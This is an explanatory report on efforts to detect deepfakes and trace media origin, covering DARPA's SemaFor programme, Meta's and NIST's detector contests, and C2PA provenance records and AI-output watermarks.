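# DARPA's SemaFor Among Efforts to Detect Deepfakes and Trace the Origin of Media

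## What SemaFor tried to do and how well its tools worked

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, ran the Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) research programme from 2020 to September 2024. The programme paid universities and companies to build detectors, software that infers from the content alone whether an image, recording, video or text is synthetic (wholly or partly generated by software) or manipulated. Because these results are inferences, they carry an error rate. In the rival approach, a cooperating maker, such as a camera manufacturer or an AI company, attaches a signed provenance record to the file or hides a watermark in the content, which matching software can read later. This approach depends on makers' cooperation, which detection doesn't need, and a file without a record or watermark may be genuine or fake.

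Before SemaFor, DARPA ran Media Forensics (MediFor), a programme on images and video, from 2016 to 2020. In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, announced the results of a public contest for detectors of deepfakes, synthetic media that falsely show a real person saying or doing something. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran an open forensics challenge during the SemaFor years and started evaluations of generative AI in 2024. Companies also organized work on provenance during this period. Adobe launched the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019, and in 2021 a group of companies founded C2PA, which writes the technical standard for provenance records.

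### The tasks and the teams

Matt Turek, who managed SemaFor in its first years, explained its tasks to prospective contractors with an invented news story in *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (Turek, 2019). In the story, Bob Smith of "NewsWire" reports that a violent crowd protested outside the US Capitol on a rainy spring day. The report comes with pictures and an audio clip in which a speaker welcomes people to a beautiful spring day and the crowd cheers. Detection means deciding whether such a package is false, and here the text describes rain and violence but the recording has neither. Attribution means working out which generator, person or organization an item came from, and whether that fits its claimed source. Smith is a technology reporter who does not cover protests, the vocabulary suggests a different writer, and NewsWire uses pictures differently. Characterization means inferring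 the purpose of a manipulation. Turek classed the story as malicious because of the number of contradictions, the unsupported word "violent" and the false claim that it came from a credible outlet.

DARPA wanted each of these verdicts to come with evidence that an analyst could check. For example, one face detector in DARPA's *About Analytic Catalog* displays the suspect picture beside the closest match that the image generator StyleGAN2 can produce. If the two look nearly identical, StyleGAN2 or a closely related generator probably made the face.

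*Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), which Turek co-wrote, groups the clues into three kinds: digital, physical and semantic integrity. Digital integrity concerns the traces that cameras and software leave in a file. For instance, a camera's sensor leaves a faint noise pattern in its pictures, and a pasted region may lack it. Physical integrity concerns whether an image obeys the laws of physics. A composite can be detected if its shadows imply two different suns. Semantic integrity concerns whether an item's meaning is consistent, both internally and with outside facts. A video lacks it if the weather shown does not match the weather at the stated place and time.

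SemaFor took its name from semantic clues, and DARPA's case for the programme relied on them. According to DARPA's *SemaFor*, falsifiers could often fool statistical detectors with a little extra effort, while the generators of the day kept making errors of meaning, such as faces with mismatched earrings. But much of what worked best in SemaFor was not semantic.

DARPA divided the work among four groups. As DARPA (2021) announced, teams under Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley wrote the analytics, which were the programme's detection, attribution and characterization algorithms. Lockheed Martin led the team that had to integrate the analytics into one system, combine their scores and evidence, and rank items for an analyst's attention. PAR Government Systems started as the evaluation lead, responsible for curating test data and grading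 the other groups' work. Aptima later described itself as the programme's test and evaluation lead. Turek's rules barred the evaluator from building or integrating analytics, because it would have been evaluating its own work. The fourth group, which included NVIDIA, Google and New York University, forecast what falsifiers might do next and turned the forecasts into challenge problems.

SemaFor judged its detectors by two numbers. The probability of detection, p(D), is the share of manipulated items that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags. Neither means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect p(D). Turek set a target of 80% detection at 10% false positives for the first 18 months, and 90% at 5% for the final phase. In a stream of 10,000 items that contains 100 fakes, a detector that met the final target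 would catch 90 fakes and wrongly flag 495 genuine items. An analyst would still have a lot of checking to do, because only about 15% of the flags would be right.

Researchers often report a third number, the AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUC sums up performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a user will get at the one they choose.

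### The StyleGAN3 experiment

The programme's best-known result came in 2021, from a test on an unseen generator, meaning one whose output was not in a detector's training data. The generator was NVIDIA's StyleGAN3, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN learns to make images by training against a second network that learns to spot its fakes. NVIDIA delayed StyleGAN3's release while SemaFor's teams tested their detectors on its images. The teams had no StyleGAN3 images to train on and did not know its architecture, but Christodorescu and colleagues report that the detectors reached an AUC above 0.99. NVIDIA then published the generator, and the detectors were released the same day.

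The result is useful because StyleGAN3 was held back from public release. Once a generator is public, its images spread, and nobody can be certain that a detector wasn't trained on some of them. Developers can also tune their detectors to that generator before the test. Neither could happen with StyleGAN3. The test also resembled defending against an adversary who has built a generator in private, which is harder than the usual problem. Luebke explains in *How Researchers Use NVIDIA AI to Help Mitigate Misinformation* that building a detector is comparatively straightforward when the generator's workings are known.

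The top-ranked detector came from the Politecnico di Milano. Mandelli, Bonettini and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting GAN-generated Images by Orthogonal Training of Multiple CNNs*, trained five neural networks on deliberately different collections of images: one on only animal faces, another on only human faces, and others on wider mixtures, with different treatment of compression. Each network examined nearly 200 small squares from a picture and classified the whole picture as synthetic if even one square looked synthetic. They reasoned that a network can learn real photographs well because these are easy to collect and stay much the same, whereas fakes keep changing. Averaging the five networks' scores gave an AUC of 0.9995.

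That score is excellent, but the test was easier than the phrase "unseen generator" suggests. StyleGAN3 was the successor to StyleGAN2, and StyleGAN2 images were in the training data. The test and training pictures also came from the same three public image collections (photographs of human faces, faces from artworks, animal faces), though Mandelli and colleagues had kept the real images used in the test out of the training data. The individual networks' scores show how much this familiarity helped. The network trained only on human faces scored about 0.6 on StyleGAN3's animals, a little better than guessing. The one trained only on animals, without compressed images, did almost perfectly on unaltered human faces but fell to about 0.42, worse than guessing, when the faces were resized and compressed. The ensemble did well because its networks, taken together, had been trained on every condition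 in the test.

Other teams did less well. Kitware (2021) reported an AUC of 0.92 for its detector on the StyleGAN3 images. *GAN-Scanner*, by Yacoob at the University of Maryland, gives results for two settings of a face detector that he had frozen in early 2021. The stricter setting caught 60% of StyleGAN3 faces and wrongly flagged about 7% of the 27,000 unreleased genuine faces that NVIDIA supplied. The looser setting caught 83% and wrongly flagged about 13%. When the images had been rescaled and compressed in ways unknown to Yacoob, the detector caught 42–43% at the stricter setting and 65–67% at the looser. Luebke reports up to 95% accuracy for the same detector on StyleGAN3, but no StyleGAN3 result in Yacoob's table is that high.

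Yacoob's detector was built around StyleGAN2, yet it did even worse on MobileStyleGAN, a slimmed-down version of that generator, catching between 27% and 38% of its images. A detector that works on one generator may therefore miss images from a closely related one, and its results are little guide to how it will perform on generators of a quite different design. Within a year of the experiment, diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step, had replaced GANs as the leading image generators.

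The experiment is also hard to count as a success for semantic forensics. The winning networks analyzed squares of 128 by 128 pixels, usually far too small to contain both of a face's earrings. They detected statistical traces, the kind of clue DARPA had expected to become insufficient.

### Models of one person

Another line of work, which began in MediFor, avoids the problem of unseen generators by modeling how a particular person moves instead of modeling the generators. To build this person-of-interest model, software tracks the person's head position and small facial muscle movements through about an hour of video known to be genuine, and learns which movements tend to occur together. It then checks whether the face in a new video moves the same way.

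Christodorescu and colleagues report that these models could tell the real individual from a human impersonator, a deepfake and an impersonator with a deepfaked face, but they give no error rates. Each model needs footage only of the genuine person, so a new generator does not make its training data obsolete, at least until generators can copy mannerisms as well as faces. However, somebody must build a separate model for each individual from trustworthy footage. This is practical for a president or a news presenter, who appears in many hours of video, but does little for a private citizen. Christodorescu and colleagues also note that the models still needed work on a wider range of camera angles and did not yet include gestures, body pose or speech.

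### The 111-task evaluation

*Human-AI Collaboration for Synthetic Media Detection in Training and Operations* (Cassani, Davinroy and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest account of how the tools performed, summarizing tests over 111 tasks in detection, attribution and characterization. Cassani, Davinroy and their colleagues all worked for Aptima, which led the evaluation and in 2025 won a contract to commercialize SemaFor's tools. Because the company has a reason to present the tools well, the paper's several weak results are more believable than its strong ones.

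The analytics did best on AI-generated images. They also did consistently well on synthetic audio, though they scored lower on some generators and on "laundered" recordings, processed to hide the traces of synthesis. On paste splicing, which inserts part of one picture into another, p(D) fell to 0.47, so the software missed more than half the manipulated images. A splice made entirely from genuine photographs contains no generator's trace to find. General deepfake detection in video averaged a p(D) of 0.71, and performance declined on the output of newer models.

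Both figures are below the 80% that Turek had set for the programme's first phase, although his targets covered a different mix of tasks. Cassani and colleagues give no false-positive rate for either, so it is unclear how many genuine videos the software flagged while catching 71% of the fakes. They also give numbers only for the two failures, and describe the successes as "impressive" or "consistently high". The broad ranking of tasks seems safe to accept, but it seems unwise to treat any of these results as an error rate for a tool in use.

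The tools performed worst on the semantic tasks. Some analytics could sort items by simple labels, such as the category of audience a message was aimed at, but they did poorly at interpreting intent and at recognizing recontextualization, where a real picture illustrates a false story. The hardest task was checking for contradictions between media, such as a headline and its photograph or a video and its sound. This was roughly the Bob Smith problem that Turek had used to introduce the programme in 2019.

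More than 300 people took the human baseline tests. They were right about two-thirds of the time on manipulated images and 48% of the time on AI-written text, slightly worse than chance. The analytics did better than people on most tasks, generally including the identification of propaganda tactics. The two-thirds figure can't be compared with the 0.47 for splicing to show that people are better at spotting splices, because it covers image manipulations in general and measures the share of correct answers, while p(D) measures only the share of manipulated items that a detector flags.

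Aptima also showed prototypes to people working in the US military, law enforcement and news organizations. These users cared more about explanation than accuracy or speed, and wanted to know what a tool had detected, how it worked and when they could trust it. Early versions combined the outputs of several analytics into one confidence score, which confused people, particularly when the outputs conflicted. Users preferred to see the separate results, including conflicting ones, as long as each came with its context and reasons. Many did not know which tool suited which kind of file, so they ran them all.

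This finding went against the original design, since Turek had asked the integration team for a single fused score for each of the three tasks. A fused score saves time when an analyst has thousands of items to rank, but it hides the most useful information from someone judging one video, such as that a face analytic found nothing while an audio analytic flagged it. The pilots show what users liked, but Cassani and colleagues give no figures on whether people judged media more accurately with separate results than with a fused score.

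### After September 2024

DARPA started handing over SemaFor's work before the programme closed. According to DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024), it opened a public catalog of SemaFor's open-source analytics in March 2024, along with a series of open detection challenges named AI FORCE, and promised to add more tools to the catalog as they matured. The catalog has hardly changed since. In August 2026 its table was still dated March 19, 2024, and four audio detectors still had no code, only a note that it would be published soon.

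The tools in the catalog have also aged. The newest text generator it lists is GPT-3.5, and one of its image detectors was trained on images from generators that predate both StyleGAN3 and diffusion models. An attribution tool matches a news article to one of 30 outlets by how the outlet's website compresses images, so it works only for articles from those outlets. Researchers can still learn from these methods, but the tools are unlikely to be much help in checking a video made in 2026.

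The research community that DARPA had assembled has fared better. Under an agreement described in DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, took over AI FORCE in March 2025 and agreed to award research grants at academic conferences. The institute has since run a series of contests called SAFE. Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues (2025) describe one on synthetic speech in *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*, and Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues (2026) describe one on video that drew more than 600 submissions from 12 teams. In a later contest on edited images, entrants had to detect the edit and mark the altered region. The winners included Sara Mandelli and Paolo Bestagini, two of the researchers behind the best StyleGAN3 detector, according to Politecnico di Milano's *ISPL-Realynx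 Ranks First Across All Tasks in SAFE 2026 Image Forensics Challenge* (2026).

Aptima (2025) announced in May that DARPA's Commercial Strategy Office had awarded it a contract to bring the tools to market. The work includes finding buyers and developing prototypes for use outside military and classified settings, according to Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*. Aptima is now responsible for finding customers for tools it evaluated, although DARPA had earlier kept its evaluator from building them. Its staff have since published the evaluation and helped organize the SAFE contests. Both are useful to researchers, but neither gives a working detector to the newsrooms and police forces that tried the prototypes.

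## Public tests of detectors: Meta's contest and the NIST evaluations

DARPA mostly tested detectors that it had paid for. Meta, NIST and academic groups have run tests that outsiders could enter, so their results are more informative about the field as a whole. The main question in all these tests is whether a detector works on fakes unlike those in its training data. People who make fakes choose their own tools, so a detector that recognizes only familiar generators is of little use. Organizers can answer this question only if they keep the test fakes, and preferably the generators that made them, away from the entrants, and some did this much better than others.

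### Meta's Deepfake Detection Challenge

Meta opened its contest in December 2019 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and offered $1 million in prizes. By the end of March 2020, 2,114 entrants had submitted 35,109 models, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020).

Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) describe in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* how they paid 3,426 actors, who agreed to let software alter their faces, and filmed them indoors and outdoors without professional lighting. The training set had 119,154 ten-second clips, of which 100,000 were deepfakes. Most of the face swaps came from autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then redraw it. One part of the network learns to compress both people's faces, keeping features such as pose and lighting, and two other parts each learn to redraw one person. Passing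 Anna's compressed face to the part that redraws Beth gives a video of Anna with Beth's face.

Meta ran entrants' code on a final test set of 10,000 clips that the entrants never saw. Half of the clips came from the contest's own footage and showed people who appeared in no earlier set. Some had new distortions, such as a dog-face filter or a flower crown, but the face-swapping methods were the same as in the training data. The other half came from the internet and included deepfakes that other people had made with their own tools, so only this half could test detectors on unfamiliar generators.

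The best model on the public leaderboard, which used a separate set of 4,000 clips, scored 82.56%. On the hidden set the winner, Selim Seferbekov, scored 65.18%. He had been fourth on the public leaderboard, and the four entrants behind him had been 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th. Meta called both percentages "accuracy", but it chose the winners by a different measure, log loss:

log loss = −(1/n) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

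Here n is the number of clips, p is the probability the detector assigns to a clip being fake, and y is 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine clip. Each clip adds to the sum only the logarithm of the probability that the detector assigned to the right answer. A perfect detector scores 0, and one that assigns 0.5 to every clip scores −ln 0.5, or 0.693. Confident mistakes carry a heavy penalty. If a detector gives the right answer a probability of 0.01, the penalty for that clip is 4.6, more than six times the penalty for a probability of 0.5.

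Seferbekov's log loss was 0.42798, and e to the power −0.42798 is 0.6518. The "accuracy" of 65.18% is therefore almost certainly the geometric mean of the probabilities that his detector gave to the right answers, not the share of clips it got right, which could be quite different. A detector that gave the right answer a probability of 0.65 on every clip would have about the same log loss and an accuracy of 100%. *Deepfakes Detection with Automatic Face Weighting* (2020) also warns that methods with good accuracy could do very badly on log loss. Dolhansky and colleagues report log loss, precision and AUC for the leading models but no accuracy, so the winner's true accuracy remains unknown.

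They do report the winner's log loss separately for each half of the hidden set. The right-hand column below shows each score converted in the same way as the 65.18%.

| Winner's results | Log loss | Geometric mean probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clips made for the contest | 0.198 | 0.82 |
| Clips from the web | 0.661 | 0.52 |
| Whole hidden set | 0.428 | 0.65 |
| Constant guess of 0.5, for comparison | 0.693 | 0.50 |

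The five prizewinners did about as well on contest-made clips as the best model had on the public leaderboard, even though the faces were new. Almost all of the drop from 82% to 65% came from the web clips. On those, the winner barely beat a constant guess, and the third-placed team, NTechLab, did worse than a constant guess, with a log loss of 0.704.

The detectors still usually scored a fake web clip above a genuine one, with a best AUC of 0.734, but their scores were far too overconfident. That AUC is also too low for most practical uses. When the winning detector's threshold was low enough to catch 90% of the web fakes, only 54% of the clips it flagged were fake. If half of the web clips were fake, as in the hidden set as a whole, it wrongly flagged about 77% of the genuine ones, compared with SemaFor's final target of 5%.

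With a strict threshold that caught only a tenth of the web fakes, the winner was right in 98% of its flags, which implies a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. But Dolhansky and colleagues point out that deepfakes may make up less than one in a million of the videos on a real platform. At one in a million, the detector would flag about 2,000 genuine videos for every fake on the platform, and would miss nine out of ten fakes.

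The contest was also much narrower than SemaFor. The task was only to detect whether a clip contained a swapped face, with no attribution or characterization. Some clips had a swapped voice, but the rules didn't count that as a deepfake. This narrow task made it possible to rank thousands of entries by one number, but even a perfect score wouldn't have shown whether a detector could catch a genuine video with a false caption. Meta concluded that progress might have to come from context and provenance as well as from the pixels.

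### From MediFor to the Open Media Forensics Challenge

NIST had been testing detectors for DARPA since 2017, through yearly evaluations for MediFor, SemaFor's predecessor. Guan, Lee and colleagues (2021) report in *Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC) 2020-2021* that outsiders rarely took part because each team had to package its detector as working software and submit it to DARPA's computers. This suited the 11 teams under contract but was too much work for most other researchers. In 2019, the best of DARPA's teams reached an AUC of 0.866 at telling manipulated images from untouched ones.

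In 2020 NIST replaced these closed evaluations with the Open Media Forensics Challenge, which anyone could enter for free. Entrants downloaded the test files, ran their detectors on their own computers and uploaded the scores. The first tasks were to detect manipulated images and videos, and to detect those altered with a GAN. For images, entrants could also mark the altered region. NIST later added tasks on deepfakes, splices and steganography (hiding messages in images).

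Much of the test material in the open challenge was no longer secret. NIST reused 16,029 test images from its 2019 evaluation for DARPA after it had published the answers. One former DARPA team had scored an AUC of 0.81 on those images in 2019, and scored 0.99 after training on the 2019 dataset. Guan and colleagues report both scores to show how much training data matters. The leaderboard on NIST's *Open Media Forensics Challenge* lists an AUC of 0.99 in first place, apparently from the same run, without mentioning that the team had trained on the 2019 dataset. The 0.81 score is the one that reflects performance on unfamiliar manipulations, and the best newcomer scored only 0.62.

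Few others took part in NIST's challenge. In the first cycle, 224 researchers obtained the data and 59 registered, but by June 2024 only two teams appeared on the main image leaderboard, and nobody had submitted results for manipulated videos or splices. Researchers had told NIST that they lacked the time, money and training data to take part. The best AUC was 0.69 for deepfaked images and 0.82 for deepfaked videos. The only team on the steganography task did little better than guessing. NIST has since closed the challenge.

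The challenge had so few entrants that it is weak evidence of the state of the art. NIST's longer record is more useful. Guan and colleagues found that when NIST replaced its test data from one year to the next, detectors performed worse until their developers retrained them. Detectors had shown the same weakness on Meta's web clips.

NIST had some contact with SemaFor but did not lead the programme's own evaluation. Guan and colleagues drew on SemaFor to describe the field, and they list its datasets among those that NIST's research-protection office had approved.

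### Generators against detectors

In April 2024, a month after DARPA opened its AI FORCE contests, NIST launched GenAI, a programme that recruits some teams to build generators and others to build detectors. Earlier tests had used a fixed collection of fakes, but GenAI's generator teams can improve their systems between rounds after seeing how the detectors scored them. This is closer to real life, where people who make fakes can react to detectors.

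*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which used text. Each generator received about 25 news articles on a topic and wrote a summary of up to 250 words. Detectors received a mixture of machine and human summaries, without the articles, and scored the likelihood that a language model had written each one. In the first round, NIST generated all the machine summaries itself with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the next two rounds, the generator teams supplied most of them.

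Although 172 organizations and individuals registered, only six generator teams and 11 detector teams took part. Eight detector teams entered the second round and six the third.

On the GPT summaries in the first round, detectors' AUCs ranged from about 0.4 to 1. Of one team's entries, one scored 0.996 against GPT-3.5 and another 0.48. In the third round, one detector reached an AUC of about 0.997 against at least 26 of the 50 generator entries, including GPT-4. Another scored 0.008 against one generator, which means it rated the human summary as more machine-like than the generated one in over 99% of pairs. Some generators fooled most detectors, while a few detectors caught almost every generator. Whether AI text can be detected therefore depends heavily on the detector and the generator.

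High AUCs became more common over the three rounds, which Iyer and colleagues take as a sign that detectors improved. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. Five of the 11 teams had left by the third round, and they may have been the weaker ones. One team made 92 of the 161 entries in that round, so the distribution of scores largely reflects its work. The third test set also reused 270 machine summaries from the second, on which the remaining teams had already received scores. And the pilot covered only news summaries written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine, not text that people write with AI's help.

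NIST has since expanded GenAI, scheduling two challenges to start in October 2026. The text challenge adds a third kind of team, which writes the prompts for the generators. The image watermark challenge tests how well teams can embed and detect watermarks. Challenges on AI-generated images and audio are to follow. The programme's main page, which uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI, showed results only from the text pilot that autumn.

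A separate GenAI project concerns deepfakes in forensic work. According to NIST's *GenAI*, the researchers start with generated faces that belong to no real person, then swap faces, bodies and surroundings. They also apply adversarial attacks, alterations designed to mislead a detector, while keeping the picture realistic to people. Face-verification software then checks that the swaps are convincing. This should be a harder test than Meta's, which used mostly random distortions, because the attacks target detectors' weaknesses.

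### Detectors on recent fakes

NIST justifies the deepfake project by citing a 45–50% fall in detectors' performance between academic tests and operational use. The figure almost certainly comes from *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which reports that AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The test material was suspicious media that circulated in 2024. Most of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service popular with journalists, and some came from posts that X users had flagged. Nine open-source detectors scored AUCs between 0.43 and 0.63 on this material, compared with 0.87 to 1.00 on the data in their original papers.

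A 50% fall in AUC reduces a nearly perfect detector to guessing. But NIST's summary is too broad, because the figure applies only to free detectors used exactly as their makers released them. The best commercial detectors reached AUCs of 0.79 for video, 0.90 for images and 0.93 for audio. The audio score is probably too high, because the labelers had relied partly on commercial detectors to decide which doubtful recordings were fake. TrueMedia.org's users tended to send files that they couldn't judge themselves, so the collection was harder to classify than ordinary traffic. The 50% figure for video also looks wrong, since the AUCs that Chandra and colleagues list for the three video detectors fall by about 41% on average.

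Unfamiliar data explains much of the failure. When Chandra and colleagues retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest, the best video AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.82 and the best audio AUC from 0.58 to 0.92. Even after retraining, background music, which anyone can add to a recording, lowered the accuracy of the audio detectors by about 18%, mostly because they missed more fakes.

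Results for still images have improved greatly since then. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, describe an open contest that drew 511 registrants and was completed by 20 teams. The organizers used 42 generators released between 2022 and 2026. They gave the teams training images from 20 open-source generators and withheld most of the best open models and the commercial ones, such as Google's Nano Banana. They generated the fakes from written descriptions of real photographs and matched their sizes and compression to those of real pictures, so that detectors couldn't rely on such differences. They then applied one to five random distortions, such as blur, noise or compression, to half of the test images.

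The winning team, MICV from Ant Group, had an AUC of 0.997 on clean images and 0.972 on distorted ones. Ant International was almost level, and the third team was well behind, at 0.925 on distorted images. However, both leading teams had made training images with Qwen-Image, one of the generators the organizers had held back, and MICV had also bought samples from commercial generators, including a version of Nano Banana. Their scores therefore show what a well-resourced team can do if it keeps collecting output from new generators.

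The results of the team Shallow Real are better evidence of how detectors handle unseen generators. The team trained only on the official images and one public dataset, so it probably had few images, if any, from the newest commercial models. It still scored 0.995 on clean images, the third-best result, but fell to 0.834 on distorted images and finished ninth. Damage to the file may now be a bigger obstacle than an unfamiliar generator, at least for pictures generated entirely from a text prompt, which were the only fakes in this contest. That is a serious weakness, because people routinely crop, resize and recompress pictures before they reach a detector.

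## Provenance records and watermarks: how they work and where they fail

Cropping and recompression cause trouble for detectors, which have only the content to work from. A provenance record avoids this problem by stating a file's origin and edits in signed data attached to the file. It differs from provenance reconstruction, a forensic task with a similar name, and from SemaFor's attribution. Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a street protest and an editor crops it. A forger then pastes in smoke from a photograph of a factory fire and posts the result as a news agency's picture of a riot.

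Provenance reconstruction traces the forged picture back to its sources without a provenance record. To test this in its evaluations for MediFor, NIST gave software a suspect image and a large pool of other images. The software had to find the related images and draw a graph showing which came from which. In this example, a correct graph would have arrows from the pictures of the protest and the factory fire to the forgery. The result is an inference, like a detector's, and the method can't succeed if the pool lacks the originals.

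A provenance record would list the capture and the crop if the camera and the editor's software had both written entries at the time. It would list the smoke only if the forger's software had also added an entry. A check would show that the file had changed since the last signature if the forger left the old record in place, but there would be nothing to check if the forger deleted it.

SemaFor's attribution tools, which look for an item's true source, would compare the picture with the agency's own work to estimate whether it came from the agency. If a generator had made the smoke, the tools would also try to identify it.

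### The organizations behind Content Credentials

Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) promotes provenance records and publishes free software for writing and reading them. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the standard, and records that follow it are publicly called Content Credentials. According to Wersényi and Koech's *Content Credentials* (2026), C2PA dates from 2021, when the CAI's backers joined with Project Origin, which Microsoft and the BBC had started in 2019 to counter disinformation in the news. The founding members were Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, lists Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Sony among the companies that have since joined C2PA's steering committee, and counts over 400 other members.

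DARPA seems to have had no part in founding either group. The closest link is through Adobe. In 2019, researchers at Adobe and Berkeley built a detector for faces altered with a Photoshop tool, with support from DARPA's MediFor program.

### One photograph from camera to reader

When the photographer at the protest presses the shutter, a camera that supports the standard writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the picture such as the time and camera settings. C2PA (2025) defines 20 standard assertions and requires two in every record. One lists the actions performed on the file, such as "created" or "edited", and the other ties the record to the file.

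A cryptographic hash ties a provenance record to its file. The hash is a short number h = H(x) that a standard function H computes from the file's bytes x. The same bytes always give the same hash, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. The function is also designed to prevent anyone from constructing a second file with the same hash.

Next, the camera combines the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key that it keeps secret, producing a signature s = Sign(private key, claim). The matching public key is in a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the key's owner. Anyone can then run Verify(public key, claim, s), which should succeed only if s was made with the matching private key and the claim has not changed since. Because the claim covers the hash, the signature protects the picture as well as the statements about it. A separate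 time-stamp authority can add a signed date, which keeps the record valid after the certificate expires.

When an editor crops a picture, its bytes change and the camera's hash no longer matches. The editing software checks the camera's record, then writes a new one and signs it with its own key. The new record includes the old version as an "ingredient", along with the result of the check, the action performed and a hash of the cropped file. Each later program that supports the standard adds a record in the same way. Under the current rules, only approved devices and programs can sign these records. A newspaper that wants its name attached to the picture adds a separate identity statement, signed with a second certificate.

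A reader's software recomputes the hash of the file it received, compares it with the hash in the record, and verifies the signature. It then checks that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. It should also check that the authority has not revoked the certificate, though some software has skipped this step.

A valid result proves that the holder of a particular key, whom a listed authority had vouched for, signed these statements about this exact file. It does not prove that the statements are true, as C2PA says. A camera would sign a picture of a staged protest, and a newspaper could sign a false caption. Even a true statement that a camera took the picture does not rule out that it photographed a screen, so Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a check that the subject was three-dimensional.

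The history can also have gaps. If a program edits the file without updating the record, a later signer can attach a new one, and C2PA accepts that readers must then rely on that signer. IPTC advises newsrooms to delete all earlier records when they publish and write a new one containing only the facts they will vouch for. This protects sources, but it gives readers the newsroom's signed statement instead of a record going back to the camera.

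### Recovering a lost record

Social networks routinely resize and recompress uploads, which changes the bytes so that the hash no longer matches. Many networks also drop the record altogether. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an online database and use the picture itself to find it. The link can be a watermark, which hides an identifier in the picture before publication, or a fingerprint, a set of features that software computes from the picture without altering it. A reader's software can extract the identifier or compute the fingerprint from a copy that has lost its record, then search the database for the match.

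Both methods tolerate small changes, so they are less certain than a hash, and either can miss a match or return the wrong record. C2PA recommends that a person review any record found by fingerprint, and IPTC suggests storing a thumbnail of the original for comparison. The forged protest picture might still match the original's record, and a reviewer could then see from the thumbnail that the original street had no smoke.

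Recovery is also cumbersome. There is no way to tell in advance which company's watermark a picture contains, so the standard requires checking software to query every registered system. Adobe has proposed adding a simple open watermark that identifies the right system, but this is not yet part of the standard. The databases also require funding.

### How watermarks work

A watermarking scheme has two functions. The embedding function E takes the content x, a message m and a key k, and returns marked content x′ = E(x, m, k) that people can hardly distinguish from the original. The detection function D takes a file and a key, and returns the message, or "no mark" if it finds no mark. The message can be an identifier for a provenance record or a label indicating that a certain company's model made the file.

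In one common design for watermarking text, the model uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary into two halves before each new word, then slightly favors words from one half. Someone writing without the key will pick from the favored half about 50% of the time. In a 200-word passage, that is about 100 words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. If the detection software counts 140, the total is more than five standard deviations above the expected 100, and chance would produce a count at least that high in roughly one in 100 million passages. In a 20-word passage, chance would produce at least the same share, 14 out of 20, about once in 17 passages.

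The owner of such a watermark can therefore calculate its false-positive rate in advance, which the maker of a detector can't do. But the method works only on text from models that add the watermark, and only if enough of the marked text remains. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests showed editing can weaken its text watermark. Ordinary processing can also damage watermarks in pictures and sound until the software no longer finds them, and people who try to remove them sometimes succeed.

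In a secret-key scheme, the same key embeds and detects the watermark. The owner can't share the key, because anyone who had it could put the mark on genuine pictures, so the public has to rely on the owner's checking service. In a publicly checkable scheme, anyone can run the detection function, ideally with a public key that can't create new marks. The public then doesn't depend on one company, but attackers can also check whether they have removed the mark.

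IPTC warns that people can easily reverse Adobe's TrustMark, an open watermarking scheme, so it protects only against accidental loss of the provenance record. IPTC also argues that a durable watermark has to be proprietary, since a published algorithm invites reverse engineering. That is too strong as a general rule, because a published algorithm can still rely on secret keys. Google has published the code for its text watermark, and users set their own secret keys.

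### Who marks AI output

Google's family of watermarks, SynthID, covers images, video, audio and text (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). Google's Gemini adds both SynthID and Content Credentials to the images it generates. In August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from AI content, but the hidden one remains (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*).

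In May 2026, OpenAI took the unusual step of adopting SynthID, a watermark from its direct competitor Google. It now puts both SynthID and Content Credentials on supported images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its API, and SynthID alone on audio. Content Credentials, which are signed records, can hold more detail, but a watermark is more likely to survive being uploaded to a social network. In October, OpenAI announced a watermark for ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU. Developers using other parts of its system can opt in.

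Anthropic has promised to watermark text and put signed records in files from Claude models launched on or after August 2, 2026, wherever people use them. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes support for older models as still in progress, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, makes the change sound complete. Microsoft and Adobe attach Content Credentials to their AI output, while Meta's image generator uses an older, unsigned metadata field.

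The public can now check for some of these marks. When reporters tested Sora, OpenAI's video app, in October 2025, neither OpenAI nor Google had opened its checker for hidden marks to the general public. OpenAI has since opened a page that checks only for marks associated with OpenAI. A positive result shows that a file came from OpenAI's tools, but not who made it or whether its caption is accurate. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that Google released its SynthID checker worldwide in October 2026, with support for Apple's models to follow.

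### Tests on social networks

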